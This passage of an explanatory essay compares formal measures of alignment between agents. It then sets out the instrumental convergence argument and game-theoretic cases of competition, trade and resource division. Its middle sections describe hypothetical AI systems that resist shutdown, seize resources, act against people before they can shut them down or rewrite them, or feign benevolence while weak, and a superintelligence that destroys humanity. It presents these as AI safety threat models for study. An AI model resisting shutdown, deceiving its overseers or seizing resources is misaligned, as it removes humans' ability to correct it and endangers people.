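Turner granted that correlation had some attractive properties but raised three objections. Correlation is symmetric, so it can't represent a case where Alice is aligned with Bob but he isn't aligned with her, as when she always cooperates and he always defects. It also ignores how the players actually choose, whereas Turner thought alignment should depend partly on what happens. And it weights every cell of the table equally, including cells that no sensible player would ever reach.

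Weighting all outcomes equally can change the correlation a lot. The payoffs of the two drivers choosing a side of the road have a correlation of 1. Suppose each driver can also hand money to the other instead of driving, which costs the giver 10 and gives the other 10, and leaves both with 0 if they both do it. The correlation over all nine outcomes is then about −0.99, even though neither driver would ever use this option, because driving on the left is better whatever the other does.

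Weighting the outcomes by how often they occur creates a different problem. If both players settle on fixed actions, their payoffs never vary, so the covariance is zero and even enemies would count as neutral.

### Kosoy's coefficient and the case of 0/0

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, answered Turner with a measure based on what Bob does for Alice. Hold Alice's strategy fixed and find the highest and lowest average payoffs that Bob could give her. His alignment with her is then

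(what Alice gets − the lowest) / (the highest − the lowest)

The coefficient is 1 if Bob does the best he can for the other player and 0 if he does the worst. In the donation game, Bob scores 1 for giving and 0 for keeping. The two players' scores can differ, and they depend on how both play, so the measure avoids the problems Turner raised about symmetry and behaviour. Turner thought it solved the problem, barring unforeseen complications.

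Bob's payoffs don't appear in the formula. Turner considered this a strength, but another participant objected that the coefficient describes how good an action is for Alice, while "aligned" normally describes an agent or its incentives. Bob's goals affect the coefficient only if we assume something about how he chooses, for example that he plays a best response. With that assumption, he scores 0 in a completely adversarial game and 1 in a common-payoff game, as he should.

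Bob can score either 1 or 0 even if he is indifferent to how well Alice does. In the café example, Alice wants to be wherever Bob is, and Bob prefers the northern café whether or not she is there. If she goes north, his choice is the best he could make for her, so he scores 1. If she goes south, the same choice is the worst for her, so he scores 0, even though his preferences are the same in both cases.

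When payoffs are fully independent, Bob has no effect on Alice, so the highest and lowest payoffs he could give her are equal and the coefficient is 0/0. Turner suggested setting it to 1 then, because someone who can't act against Alice's interests is trivially aligned with her. Kosoy preferred to leave it undefined. She argued that Bob is equally doing the worst he can for Alice, so 0 is as justified as 1, and the right convention depends on the purpose.

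Kosoy's position looks stronger if we shrink Bob's influence gradually. Suppose Bob can change Alice's payoff by only a thousandth of a unit. He scores 1 if he uses that influence to help her and 0 if he uses it to harm her, just as he would if he could change her payoff by a million units. The scores stay the same however small his influence becomes, so they don't approach a middle value as it vanishes. The coefficient divides out how much influence Bob has and measures only how he uses it, so it is undefined for the most obvious neutral agent, who has no influence.

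An older measure from economics avoids the division. *Modelling Kindness* (2018) describes the economist Matthew Rabin's definition, which applies to material payoffs such as money. Given the chooser's beliefs about what others will do, the kindness of a choice is the payoff it gives the other player minus the average of the highest and lowest payoffs the chooser could have given. If Bob can't affect Alice's payoff, as when their payoffs are fully independent, these amounts are all equal and his kindness is 0. If he can affect it, his kindness is positive exactly when Kosoy's coefficient is above one half.

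But the zero point depends on the chooser's options, because it is their midpoint. In the donation game, Bob can give Alice 3 or keep and give her nothing, so the midpoint is 1.5 and keeping has a kindness of −1.5. Now suppose he could also steal from her, gaining 2 himself and costing her 7. The midpoint between +3 and −7 is −2, so keeping has a kindness of +2. Bob keeps in both cases, with the same effect on Alice, but adding the option to steal changes his rating from unkind to kind. The midpoint supplies the baseline that a payoff table lacks, but it is not the baseline people have in mind when they say a neutral neighbour leaves them alone.

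### Moss's coefficient

Moss, who also answered Turner, compared the players' total payoff with what they could get if neither affected the other:

(average total payoff − lowest possible total) / (Alice's highest payoff + Bob's highest payoff − lowest possible total)

The benchmark is fully independent payoffs. The first two terms in the denominator are what the two players would get if each could have their favourite outcome regardless of the other. In the donation game, each player's highest payoff is 3 and the lowest total is 0. Mutual giving therefore scores 4/6, one-sided giving 2/6 and mutual keeping 0. Every zero-sum game in which something is at stake scores 0 however the players act.

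Two agents with fully independent payoffs who each do what is best for themselves score 1, the top of the scale. Partners in a common-payoff game who have found their best outcome also score 1. This makes sense for measuring how much players lose by interfering with each other, because neutral agents lose nothing. But the score doesn't work as a scale from hostile to friendly, because it puts neutral agents and perfect partners at the same point.

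Moss's coefficient also adds the two players' payoffs, so rescaling one player's payoffs changes it. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, the coefficient is 0, but multiplying Alice's payoffs by 100 raises it to about 0.5 if both players toss fair coins.

### Alignment in delegation games

Later work returned to comparing the goals themselves. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study people who delegate decisions to machines that then interact with one another. They disagree with Turner about rationality because they think alignment is a feature of the game and should not depend on how well anyone plays it, so they measure the players' capabilities separately. They also reject weighting outcomes by how likely the players are to reach them, arguing that the result of a game doesn't change how far the players' preferences agree.

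One way to compare two agents' payoffs is to first put each agent's payoffs on a standard scale by subtracting a constant and dividing by a measure of their overall size. Alignment between a person and a machine is then 1 minus half the distance between their standardised lists of payoffs, so it is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. A related measure, collective alignment, compares each member of a group with an imaginary agent that cares about the group's total payoff.

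In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the average payoff and divide by the ordinary geometric length of what remains. With those choices, and two agents with equally strong preferences, both measures reduce to the same function of the correlation *ρ*:

1 − √((1 − *ρ*)/2)

A correlation of 0 gives about 0.29, and the midpoint of the scale, 0.5, corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Neither point is special in the formula. The ends of the scale are meaningful, but where its middle falls depends on the choice of distance.

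Their opening example shows that a middling score is weak evidence of neutrality. Two self-driving cars can each take the motorway, worth 6, or the beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The cars' payoffs are nearly uncorrelated, at about 0.15, but each car halves the other's payoff by joining it on the motorway. The motorway is still the dominant action for both, so they get 3 each, although their total would be higher if one took the beachfront.

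A high score doesn't guarantee a good result either. Sourbut and colleagues construct a family of two-player games, each with a single equilibrium, in which the players choose perfectly and their collective alignment approaches 1. But the payoff they lose by playing that equilibrium approaches the whole range between their worst and ideal results. This gives some support to Turner's complaint about equal weights, since agreeing over many outcomes helps little if the players end up at one of the others.

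The table compares the measures when each player acts in their own interest and both have equally strong preferences. The entries for the common-payoff game apply when the players reach their best outcome.

| Measure | Completely adversarial | Donation game | Fully independent | Common payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Kosoy's coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 1 |
| Moss's coefficient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
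| Collective alignment | 0 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 1 |

Measures of shared preferences and measures based on lost payoff both give a low value in a completely adversarial game and a high one in a common-payoff game, so these extremes don't show which of the two a scale is tracking. The measures differ most when payoffs are independent. Two independent agents score lower on shared preferences because they don't want the same things, but higher on a measure based on lost payoff because they don't reduce each other's payoffs.

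A single number can also hide differences between subjects. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) proposes a model that measures misalignment separately for each problem area, so two agents can be aligned in one area and misaligned in another. Two neighbours might agree completely about a flood barrier but disagree completely about a shared driveway. Averaging the two could give zero, even though the neighbours have a strong reason to work together on the barrier and to fight over the driveway.

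### A scale for reactions

Ortega and Legg start from behaviour instead. Their main example is a two-armed slot machine, or bandit. In each round the machine secretly places a reward of 1 behind one of the arms, and the player wins it by pulling that arm. To test whether the machine is friendly or adversarial, they compare two strategies over 1,000 rounds. In one, the player chooses an arm by tossing a fair coin each time. In the other, the player pulls each arm 500 times according to a fixed rule. Both strategies use the arms about equally, but only the second is predictable. If predictability doesn't affect the player's winnings, the machine isn't reacting to the strategy. A friendly machine uses the player's predictability to increase those winnings, and an adversarial one uses it to reduce them.

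The model gives the player and the machine a baseline strategy each and lets them depart from it at a cost. Everything is contained in one objective function:

*J* = average payoff − (1/*α*) *D*(player) − (1/*β*) *D*(machine)

The payoff is the player's alone. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a strategy has moved from its baseline. The player chooses a strategy to maximize *J*, and *α* sets how freely the player can depart from the baseline. The machine maximizes *J* if *β* is positive and minimizes it if *β* is negative. The further *β* is from zero, the more freely the machine can change its strategy. When *β* is zero, the machine can't move from its baseline.

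The sign of *β* therefore shows whether the machine is hostile or friendly, and its magnitude shows how strongly the machine reacts. Ortega and Legg use "indifferent" to describe the behaviour of a machine with *β* = 0, not its goals, so "non-reactive" is a clearer term.

If the machine's baseline probability of making choice *z* is *Q*(*z*), and the player gets *U*(*z*) on average when it does, then the machine's best response is

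*P*(*z*) = *Q*(*z*) *e*^(*βU*(*z*)) / *N*

where *N* makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the experiment, the baseline puts the reward behind arm 1 with probability 0.4 and behind arm 2 with probability 0.6. Suppose the player always pulls arm 1 and *β* is 1. Placing the reward behind arm 1 gives the player 1, so its weight rises from 0.4 to 0.4*e*, or about 1.09. The weight of arm 2 stays at 0.6. The player therefore wins with probability 1.09/1.69, or about 0.64. For a player who always pulls arm 2, the same calculation gives 0.80. A player who splits the pulls between the two fixed arms wins about 0.72 per round.

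| Machine | *β* | Coin tosses | Always arm 1 | Always arm 2 | Average of the fixed arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

A player who chooses by coin toss wins half the time wherever the machine places the reward, so the machine has nothing to gain by changing its probabilities. Coin tosses protect the player against an enemy but also prevent a friend from helping. They also hide the machine's attitude, because all four machines look the same to a completely unpredictable player.

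With a non-reactive machine, the player faces an ordinary decision problem and should always pull the arm with the higher average. Ortega and Legg show how this changes as *β* moves away from zero in either direction, using a four-armed bandit whose best arm on average also has the least variable payoffs. Near *β* = 0, the player mostly pulls that arm. Against an adversarial machine, the player has to randomise. With a friendly enough machine, the player again picks a single arm, this time one with a lower average and more variable payoffs, because the machine can raise those payoffs more easily. A player who mistakes a friendly machine for a neutral one can therefore choose the wrong arm and earn less.

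*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses a similar arrangement to test learning agents. A friend places the rewards in one room, a foe places them in another, and in the room between them the placement is random.

The machine's reactions are also easier to observe than its attitude. Ortega and Legg propose to check whether the machine's choices carry any information about the player's private strategy once we know which arm the player pulled. If they do, the machine must have learned about the strategy in some other way, such as by spying or from past rounds. This test defines neutrality without requiring access to anyone's goals, but it has to cover several strategies, and a positive result doesn't distinguish a friend from an enemy.

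### Harm from a fixed plan

The scale measures reactions, so a machine that follows a fixed plan counts as indifferent even if the plan is very bad for the player. Suppose a bandit withholds the reward in 99% of rounds, whatever the player does, and otherwise places it behind either arm with equal probability. Its *β* is 0, yet the player wins only 0.5% of rounds, compared with about 13% for a predictable player against the very adversarial machine in the table. By this definition, a bulldozer on a fixed route through Alice's house would be neutral towards her, while someone who reacts to her every move by taking a penny would be hostile.

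The best reply is that the model has a baseline as well as *β*. The baseline measures how good or bad the machine's behavior is for the player when it isn't responding to anything, while *β* measures what happens when the player's strategy changes. The two call for different precautions. Alice can learn the bulldozer's route and move her belongings, and the bulldozer won't change course to follow them. Against an enemy, she would also have to hide where she had put them. Farmers likewise prepare for weather that could destroy a harvest without supposing that it will respond to their plans.

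This reply works if "neutral" means that Alice can treat the other agent as part of her surroundings. It also agrees with the structural definition when payoffs are separable and there are no ties, because each player then has a dominant action and is non-reactive. Bob's effect on Alice's delay in the network game therefore belongs in the baseline.

The agreement doesn't hold in the other direction, because an agent can be non-reactive for reasons unrelated to its goals. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin every round follows a fixed strategy, yet her interests are completely opposed to her opponent's. Ortega and Legg note that an agent may fail to respond because it isn't trying to maximise the payoff or because it lacks the reasoning power to do so. A friend or an enemy who knows nothing about your strategy gets a *β* of zero. If either learns more, *β* moves away from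 zero even though that agent's goals haven't changed.

An agent can also react strongly to another without caring about them. A shopkeeper who notices that a customer badly needs an umbrella may raise the price. To the customer, the shopkeeper looks like an opponent who learns her strategy and uses it against her, and a negative *β* would describe this behavior well. If customers like her tend to shop late, the same shopkeeper may stay open longer, which a positive *β* would describe. In both cases the shopkeeper is only trying to earn more, and the customer's gain or loss is a side effect.

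## The argument that indifferent agents become competitors

An indifferent agent's goals give no weight, positive or negative, to how well another agent does. Several writers on artificial intelligence expect that a powerful agent of this kind will usually act like a competitor, even though its goals are neutral. Similarly, a shopkeeper who raises the price of an umbrella leaves the customer worse off without bearing her any ill will.

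### From harmless goals to conflict

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once someone has switched it off, and it would play better with more computing power. Omohundro argues that, unless its designers are very careful, it will therefore resist being switched off, break into other machines and steal resources. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. He calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system whose designers haven't explicitly counteracted them.

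In an often-quoted line from his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, he described leaving a person alive as an opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever else the agent could have made from the same material. An indifferent agent gains nothing from a person's survival as such, so any better use for the atoms is a reason to take them.

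The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, better technology and more resources. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines the range of goals more exactly, calling a type of strategy convergent if, for most goals that have a compact description, the best strategy is of that type.

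The argument has five steps:

1. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and more options.
2. Other agents use or control some of those resources and options.
3. An indifferent agent gives no weight to what the others lose when it takes them.
4. It therefore takes them whenever they are worth more to it than they cost to get.
5. If the others are indifferent too, they do the same, so each acts against the other although neither wishes the other harm.

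A little algebra shows how the third step leads to the fourth. Suppose Bob can take something that would raise his payoff by *g*, at a cost to him of *c*, and that Alice would lose *L*. If he gives her payoff a weight of *w*, he takes it when

*g* − *c* − *wL* > 0

If *w* is positive, a large enough loss to Alice will stop Bob from taking the thing. If *w* is zero, *L* drops out and Bob takes it whenever *g* is greater than *c*, whether Alice would lose a minute of her time or her life. Rescaling Alice's payoffs changes the size of *w* but not its sign, so whether Bob is indifferent doesn't depend on the units.

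The third step is true by definition, but the first is more doubtful because many goals seem modest. Bostrom notes that people often accumulate wealth for social reasons, such as status, but he thinks a superintelligence without social rivals would still have reason to gather more than it needed to run comfortably. With advanced technology, it could turn matter and energy into faster computers, backup systems or defences, which are useful for almost any goal. Expansion would also become easier, because one self-copying probe would be enough to start settling a large part of the universe. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to protect it.

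Even a goal like making exactly 32 paperclips might not limit how much an agent does. In Bostrom's example, the agent keeps checking the paperclips it has made because there is always some chance of a mistake. The argument holds only if the agent loses almost nothing by checking. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% doubt and each check halves that doubt. The eleventh check then removes about 0.0005 of a percentage point, so even a very small disadvantage to checking would eventually make the agent stop.

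Bostrom also limits the claim. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it, or that face others of similar power. A latecomer might find that others had already claimed everything within reach. He adds that nobody yet fully understands the strategic considerations that arise when a superintelligence suspects others like it exist. His argument is therefore strongest for a single agent much more powerful than everyone else, and weaker for two neighbours of equal strength.

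### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model. The model's universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At every time step, an agent called Bob chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. Bob can use resources from one region for actions in another, but otherwise the regions don't affect each other.

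Bob's payoff depends on the final states of the regions:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent chooses the feasible plan with the highest total payoff, summed over all regions. He is indifferent to a region if its payoff is the same whatever state the region ends up in. He then acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

Suppose Bob is indifferent to the region where Alice lives. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in that region that may need resources to start, but uses none of them up and produces something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter because each step must return everything it used, so the panels qualify only if one time step is long enough for them to return the energy used to make them.

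Let *k* be the constant value that Alice's region has for Bob, and let *u* be the most he can get from the other regions without taking anything from hers. Suppose her region offers a cheap lunch that uses only resources he has to spare, and that its proceeds would let him get *v* from the other regions, where *v* is greater than *u*. A plan that takes nothing from Alice's region is worth at most *u* + *k*, which is less than the *v* + *k* he gets with the cheap lunch. Every optimal plan therefore extracts resources from Alice's region.

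This is the central theorem, and a small change to the proof extends it to an agent who cares slightly about the region. If the best and worst states of Alice's region differ in value to Bob by *d*, he still extracts resources whenever *v* is greater than *u* + *d*. For example, if *u* = 10 and *v* = 15, a *d* of 3 would not protect her region. If the cheap lunch exists but its proceeds are no use to him, it follows only that at least one optimal plan includes taking it. He would neither gain nor lose by taking it, so his goals don't determine whether he does.

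### Burning bits for energy

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate extraction with a toy world they call the Bit Universe. Every region is a row of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its payoff is the number of 1s, with each region weighted by how much the agent cares about it.

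Suppose Bob cares only about a region that starts as 0 0 0, and Alice's region starts as 0 1 0, a pattern she likes. If Bob leaves her region alone, the best he can do is burn one of his own cells and use the energy to turn another into a 1, for a payoff of 1. If he burns all three of her cells, leaving her region as X X X, he can turn all of his into 1s, for a payoff of 3.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that this is typical. If the other regions contain at least as many 0s as there are cells in Alice's region, every optimal plan burns all of her cells or all but one. Alice wouldn't necessarily be better off if Bob cared about her region. If he gives its 1s any positive weight, at most one 0 will remain there, so her pattern of two 0s and a 1 can't survive. They take this to suggest that an agent whose values are unrelated to ours would be dangerous whether or not it cared about where we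 live.

### What drives the result

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the proofs aren't difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is mainly useful for showing which assumptions the conclusion depends on. Bob can leave extra resources unused without penalty, so they can never hurt him. He knows the result of every plan and picks the best one. Only the final state counts, so a plan that takes a million steps is as good as one that reaches the same state in ten. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that Alice's region offers a "cheap lunch", meaning a way to get more resources out than Bob puts in, and that Bob can use the gain to better achieve his own goals.

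The model also contains only one agent. Alice has no moves, so she can't defend her cells, offer Bob a deal or take anything from his region. Other agents can appear only as part of the environment, with responses Bob can predict. If Alice resisted, extracting her resources might use up more than it produced, and it would no longer be a "cheap lunch". The fifth step of the argument, in which two indifferent agents each act against the other, therefore extends the model beyond what its theorems prove.

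The central theorem is also limited because it guarantees only that the agent takes at least one action that produces resources, which is much less than stripping the region bare. Buying apples from Alice's orchard could count as such an action. The destruction in the Bit Universe happens because burning is the only way to get energy and Bob always has another 0 to change.

The theorems also don't show how many goals meet their conditions. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* takes the model to suggest that the vast majority of possible goals give an agent reason to exert a lot of control over the future, but that depends on what the goals are about. Later researchers addressed the question more directly, for example with POWER, which measures a state's average usefulness across many goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at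 least some truth in the convergence claim but thinks it may have limited predictive use.

The model is more helpful against the common objection that the universe has so much energy that a powerful agent would have no reason to bother us, a view Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler. In their model, a richer region elsewhere doesn't protect Alice's, because Bob can use both. He has reason to exploit her region if it yields more resources than he uses to exploit it. They point out that sunlight delivers on the order of 10⁷ joules per day to each square metre of land, and that living matter holds on the order of 10⁸ joules per square metre on average.

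On those figures, burning every living thing would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and only once. That is a small gain for an agent that can build in space, though it might still be worth taking if it required little enough effort. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that the agent could destroy the biosphere without touching it, because the Earth would freeze if the agent enclosed the sun to collect its energy.

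### Competitors and enemies

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) say in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the danger comes from indifference, not malice, because people need scarce resources to survive and an AI may have other uses for them. Even if the victim loses everything either way, we can distinguish the two by asking whether an agent would give something up to hurt another when doing so freed no resource and opened no option. An enemy would, but not an effective competitor, which gains by reducing what another can get or do but doesn't care about the other's loss in itself.

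Suppose Bob can cut off Alice's internet connection. Doing so takes effort, so he loses 1, and Alice loses 10. It also frees capacity worth 3 to him, but only if they share a connection. The table shows Bob's overall gain, calculated with the formula above.

| Bob's weight on Alice's payoff | Shared connection | Separate connections |
|---|---|---|
| ½ (friendly) | −3 | −6 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 2 | −1 |
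| −½ (hostile) | 7 | 4 |

When Alice and Bob share a connection, Bob cuts her off whether he is indifferent or hostile, and Alice can't tell which he is from her dead connection. When they have separate connections, he cuts her off only if he is hostile. Because a payoff table doesn't record attitudes, the test is what Bob would do in a different table, where Alice's loss brings him nothing else.

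According to *But why would the AI kill us?*, one reason for a superintelligence to destroy humanity is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. Destroying them might free no resource that the agent needs, but it would remove an obstacle to its later plans. The agent would still be a competitor rather than an enemy, because it would have no reason to attack people who could never build a rival.

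Retaliation is a harder case. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with observing that an agent might change its own goals so that it values revenge on anyone who harms it, even when taking revenge harms the agent too. The change deters others if they can see it. The original agent was indifferent and changed its goals for a purely practical reason. But once someone has harmed the new agent, it would give up resources to hurt them for no further benefit, so by the test it has become a conditional enemy.

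The test also counts some people who feel no hatred as enemies. If Bob wants to be the richest person in town, he gains when Alice's money burns. Wanting to be ahead of someone means giving that person's success a negative weight, so an agent whose goal is based on rank isn't indifferent.

### Bargaining without goodwill

The distinction affects how Alice should deal with Bob. If he is indifferent, telling him how much she would suffer without a connection won't help, because her loss doesn't affect his decision. She has to change what he stands to gain or lose.

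On the shared connection, the indifferent Bob gains 2 by cutting Alice off. If she can pay him in a way that raises his payoff by as much as it lowers hers, any payment between 2 and 10 leaves both of them better off than if he cut her off. The hostile Bob gains 7 by cutting her off. He also enjoys the harm that paying does to her, so she can pay him less than 7, but she still has to pay more than about 4.7. With separate connections, the indifferent Bob leaves her alone without payment, while the hostile Bob still requires more than about 2.7.

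The indifferent Bob might threaten to cut off Alice's separate connection unless she pays. Carrying out the threat would lower his payoff by 1, so Alice has good reason to doubt him. He could make the threat credible by adopting a desire for revenge, as in Shulman's example. The same problem applies to promises, and Bostrom suggests a similar solution. An agent could make keeping its agreements a terminal goal and let others verify the change. Two indifferent agents can therefore make reliable deals without goodwill, but they need some way to enforce them.

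Some critics of Omohundro's argument expect cooperation to be the normal result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two of them. Mark Waser argued that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals, and J. Storrs Hall expected powerful AI systems to behave well because they would gain from trade. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent called Bob trades with the people in a region when that is the best way to get resources from it, but stops when force would get him more.

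The outcome therefore depends on how powerful the agent is. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so. A lower chance of winning makes the AI less inclined to fight, because it compares the expected value of conflict with that of cooperation. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the AI, defeat 0 and cooperation 60. It will fight only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If people can raise the value of cooperation to 90, it will fight only above 90%.

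Neither figure protects anyone against an agent that is certain to win. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate while that is the best way to get more digits, then turn on humanity as soon as destroying it would produce more. *But why would the AI kill us?* compares this to the fate of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses exist mostly because some people like them, which gives horses a positive weight in those people's goals.

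Past good behaviour is also weak evidence of goodwill. As Yudkowsky and colleagues point out, an AI with other goals could imitate benevolence while it was weak, because it couldn't achieve those goals if it were destroyed. An indifferent agent may therefore act like a friendly one until it no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

### Two premises

The argument rests on two premises about the agents' situation. One is that shared limits bind, meaning that a limit on some resource leaves at least one agent with less than it would otherwise use. In the Bit Universe, the limit on energy binds because Bob has three 0s to change and can't change them all with energy from his own cells. He would have needed only one of Alice's cells if his region had started as 1 1 0, and none if it had started as 1 1 1. Economists call the value of a little more of a resource its shadow price, which is zero when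 the limit doesn't bind. In his replies about probes and endless checking, Bostrom tries to show that the shadow price would almost never be zero for a powerful enough agent.

The other premise is that an agent benefits from reducing the other agent's options. This can be true even when the two have no resource in common, if one might later get in the other's way. *Instrumental Convergence*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an AI that people could shut down or rewrite at any moment. Because they control the deadline, it might have to act against them before it was ready. But other agents' options can also be useful. If there is a 1% chance that Alice will one day reduce Bob's payoff by 200, his expected loss is 2. If disabling her would reduce his payoff by only 1, it is worthwhile unless he would also lose more than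 1 by no longer being able to trade with her.

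## The case that indifferent agents can leave each other alone

An indifferent Bob leaves Alice alone whenever he would lose more than he gained by interfering with her. He does not need to care about her for this to happen. A fence may put her things out of his reach, he may gain more by trading with her than by robbing her, or he may never have had much use for what she owns.

### Dividing the resource

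Suppose Alice and Bob share a connection that carries 10 megabits per second, and each gets a payoff of 1 for every megabit they receive. A modest program requests 5 megabits. A greedy program requests 15, but the effort of setting it up lowers its user's payoff by 1. If the requests add up to more than 10, each program gets a share of the connection proportional to its request.

| | Bob: modest | Bob: greedy |
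|---|---|---|
| **Alice: modest** | 5, 5 | 2.5, 6.5 |
| **Alice: greedy** | 6.5, 2.5 | 4, 4 |

Each of them gains 1.5 by being greedy, whatever the other does, so both are greedy and both get 4. Suppose they then install a router that gives each of them up to 5 megabits. The modest program is worth 5 and the greedy one 4, regardless of what the other person runs. Their payoffs are now fully independent, and neither has a reason to be greedy.

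The connection is no faster than before, Alice and Bob would each still like more of it, and neither has started to care about the other. The router has only stopped each of them from affecting how much the other gets. It would have done this equally well by giving Bob 8 megabits and Alice 2. Dividing a resource can therefore make two agents neutral in the structural sense even if the division is unfair. Alice and Bob's interests still conflict over how to split the connection, but they have to settle that only once instead of every time they go online.

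One objection is that somebody has to enforce the division. If Bob can reprogram the router, the new payoff table omits one of his options, and the payoffs are no longer independent once it is included. A landlord could run the router, but one who is indifferent to both tenants will sell Alice's half to Bob if he outbids her. Without a third party, Alice and Bob each have to defend their own share, and the division lasts only while both prefer it to a fight.

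Suppose payoffs are proportional to the share of the resource that an agent holds, and a fight destroys a fifth of the resource and gives the rest to the winner. If Bob wins with probability *p*, fighting is worth 0.8*p* of the original resource to him. An even split is at least as good for him if *p* is at most 62.5%. The same reasoning applies to Alice, so the split holds while Bob's chance of winning is between 37.5% and 62.5%. If his chance rises to 90%, fighting is worth 72% of the resource to Bob and 8% to Alice. The even split then won't last, but any new division that gives Bob between 72% and 92% would still be better for both than a fight.

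Alice may see this coming. Suppose the odds are even this year but will be 90% in Bob's favour every year after that, and that a fight would settle ownership for good. By fighting now, Alice can expect 40% of the resource each year. If she waits, she will get at most 28% in each later year, because Bob will demand at least 72%. Even if he gave her the entire resource this year, she would gain only 60 percentage points over fighting now, and she would lose at least 12 in every later year. If more than five later years matter to her, she does better by attacking now.

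Bob would also like to avoid that fight. He would gladly promise her half the resource forever, but once he is strong he will have no reason to keep the promise. An enforced division therefore has to hold under both the current balance of strength and the changes the agents expect.

### Trading instead of taking

Trade gives the agents a reason to keep the peace even when one is somewhat stronger. Suppose Alice and Bob each own 5 apples and 5 pears. Alice values apples at 3 each and pears at 1 each, while Bob values them the other way round, so each has a payoff of 20. If Alice swaps all her pears for all of Bob's apples, each ends up with 10 of their favourite fruit and a payoff of 30. An agent who seized everything would have 10 apples and 10 pears, worth 40.

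If fighting uses up no resources and leaves the loser with nothing, an agent who wins with probability *p* gets 40*p* on average. Without trade, each agent gets 20 by not fighting, so it prefers to fight if its chance of winning is above 50%. One of them therefore wants to fight unless they are exactly evenly matched. With trade, each gets 30 by not fighting, so it prefers to fight only if its chance of winning is above 75%. Neither attacks as long as Bob's chance is between 25% and 75%.

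The threshold rises with the damage a fight would do. If fighting lowers each side's payoff by 4, the stronger agent needs a chance of winning above 85% for fighting to beat trading. If it lowers each payoff by 10, even certain victory is no better than trading. Outside help for the loser lowers the threshold. If a neighbour were sure to give the loser fruit worth 10, fighting would beat trading at any chance of winning above two thirds.

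Alice can also offer Bob more than an even swap. If Bob's chance of winning is 85%, a fight is worth 34 to him and 6 to Alice. She can offer him all her pears and let him keep slightly more than 4 of his apples, which gives him just over 34 and leaves her with almost 18. A bargain like this exists at every chance short of certainty. Once *p* is above 75%, the deal that just satisfies Bob leaves Alice with 120(1 − *p*), which is three times what she could expect from fighting. But a deal can prevent a fight and still leave Alice with very little. At 99%, Bob gets all the pears and keeps 9.6 apples, and Alice's remaining 0.4 of an apple is worth 1.2 to her.

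Exchange also needs some of the same enforcement as division. When Alice hands over her pears, she loses 5 and Bob gains 15. If we treat the two deliveries as separate choices, the exchange is the donation game from earlier with every payoff multiplied by 5 and then raised by 20. Each would most like to receive fruit without sending any, so they need to swap simultaneously, expect to deal with each other again, or have someone to punish non-delivery.

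If Alice and Bob can arrange all this, they stop being neutral. Suppose Bob's apples catch fire the day before the swap. Alice is as indifferent to Bob as before, but she would accept any loss smaller than the 10 she expected to gain from the swap to put the fire out. She is now in effect his ally, the counterpart of an effective competitor, because she gains by protecting what he has. Exchange is therefore good evidence that indifferent agents need not come into conflict, but poor evidence that they stay neutral.

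### When one agent is much stronger

The case for trade is weakest when Bob is almost certain to win. Economists often point out that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything, because each can specialise. This assumes that the weaker person keeps the land, tools and food needed to produce anything. Suppose Alice's field yields 10 baskets of grain when she works it and 15 when Bob does, after allowing for his labour. Trading for her grain can bring him at most 10 baskets, less what she needs to live on. He does better by taking the field unless he would lose more than 5 baskets in doing so.

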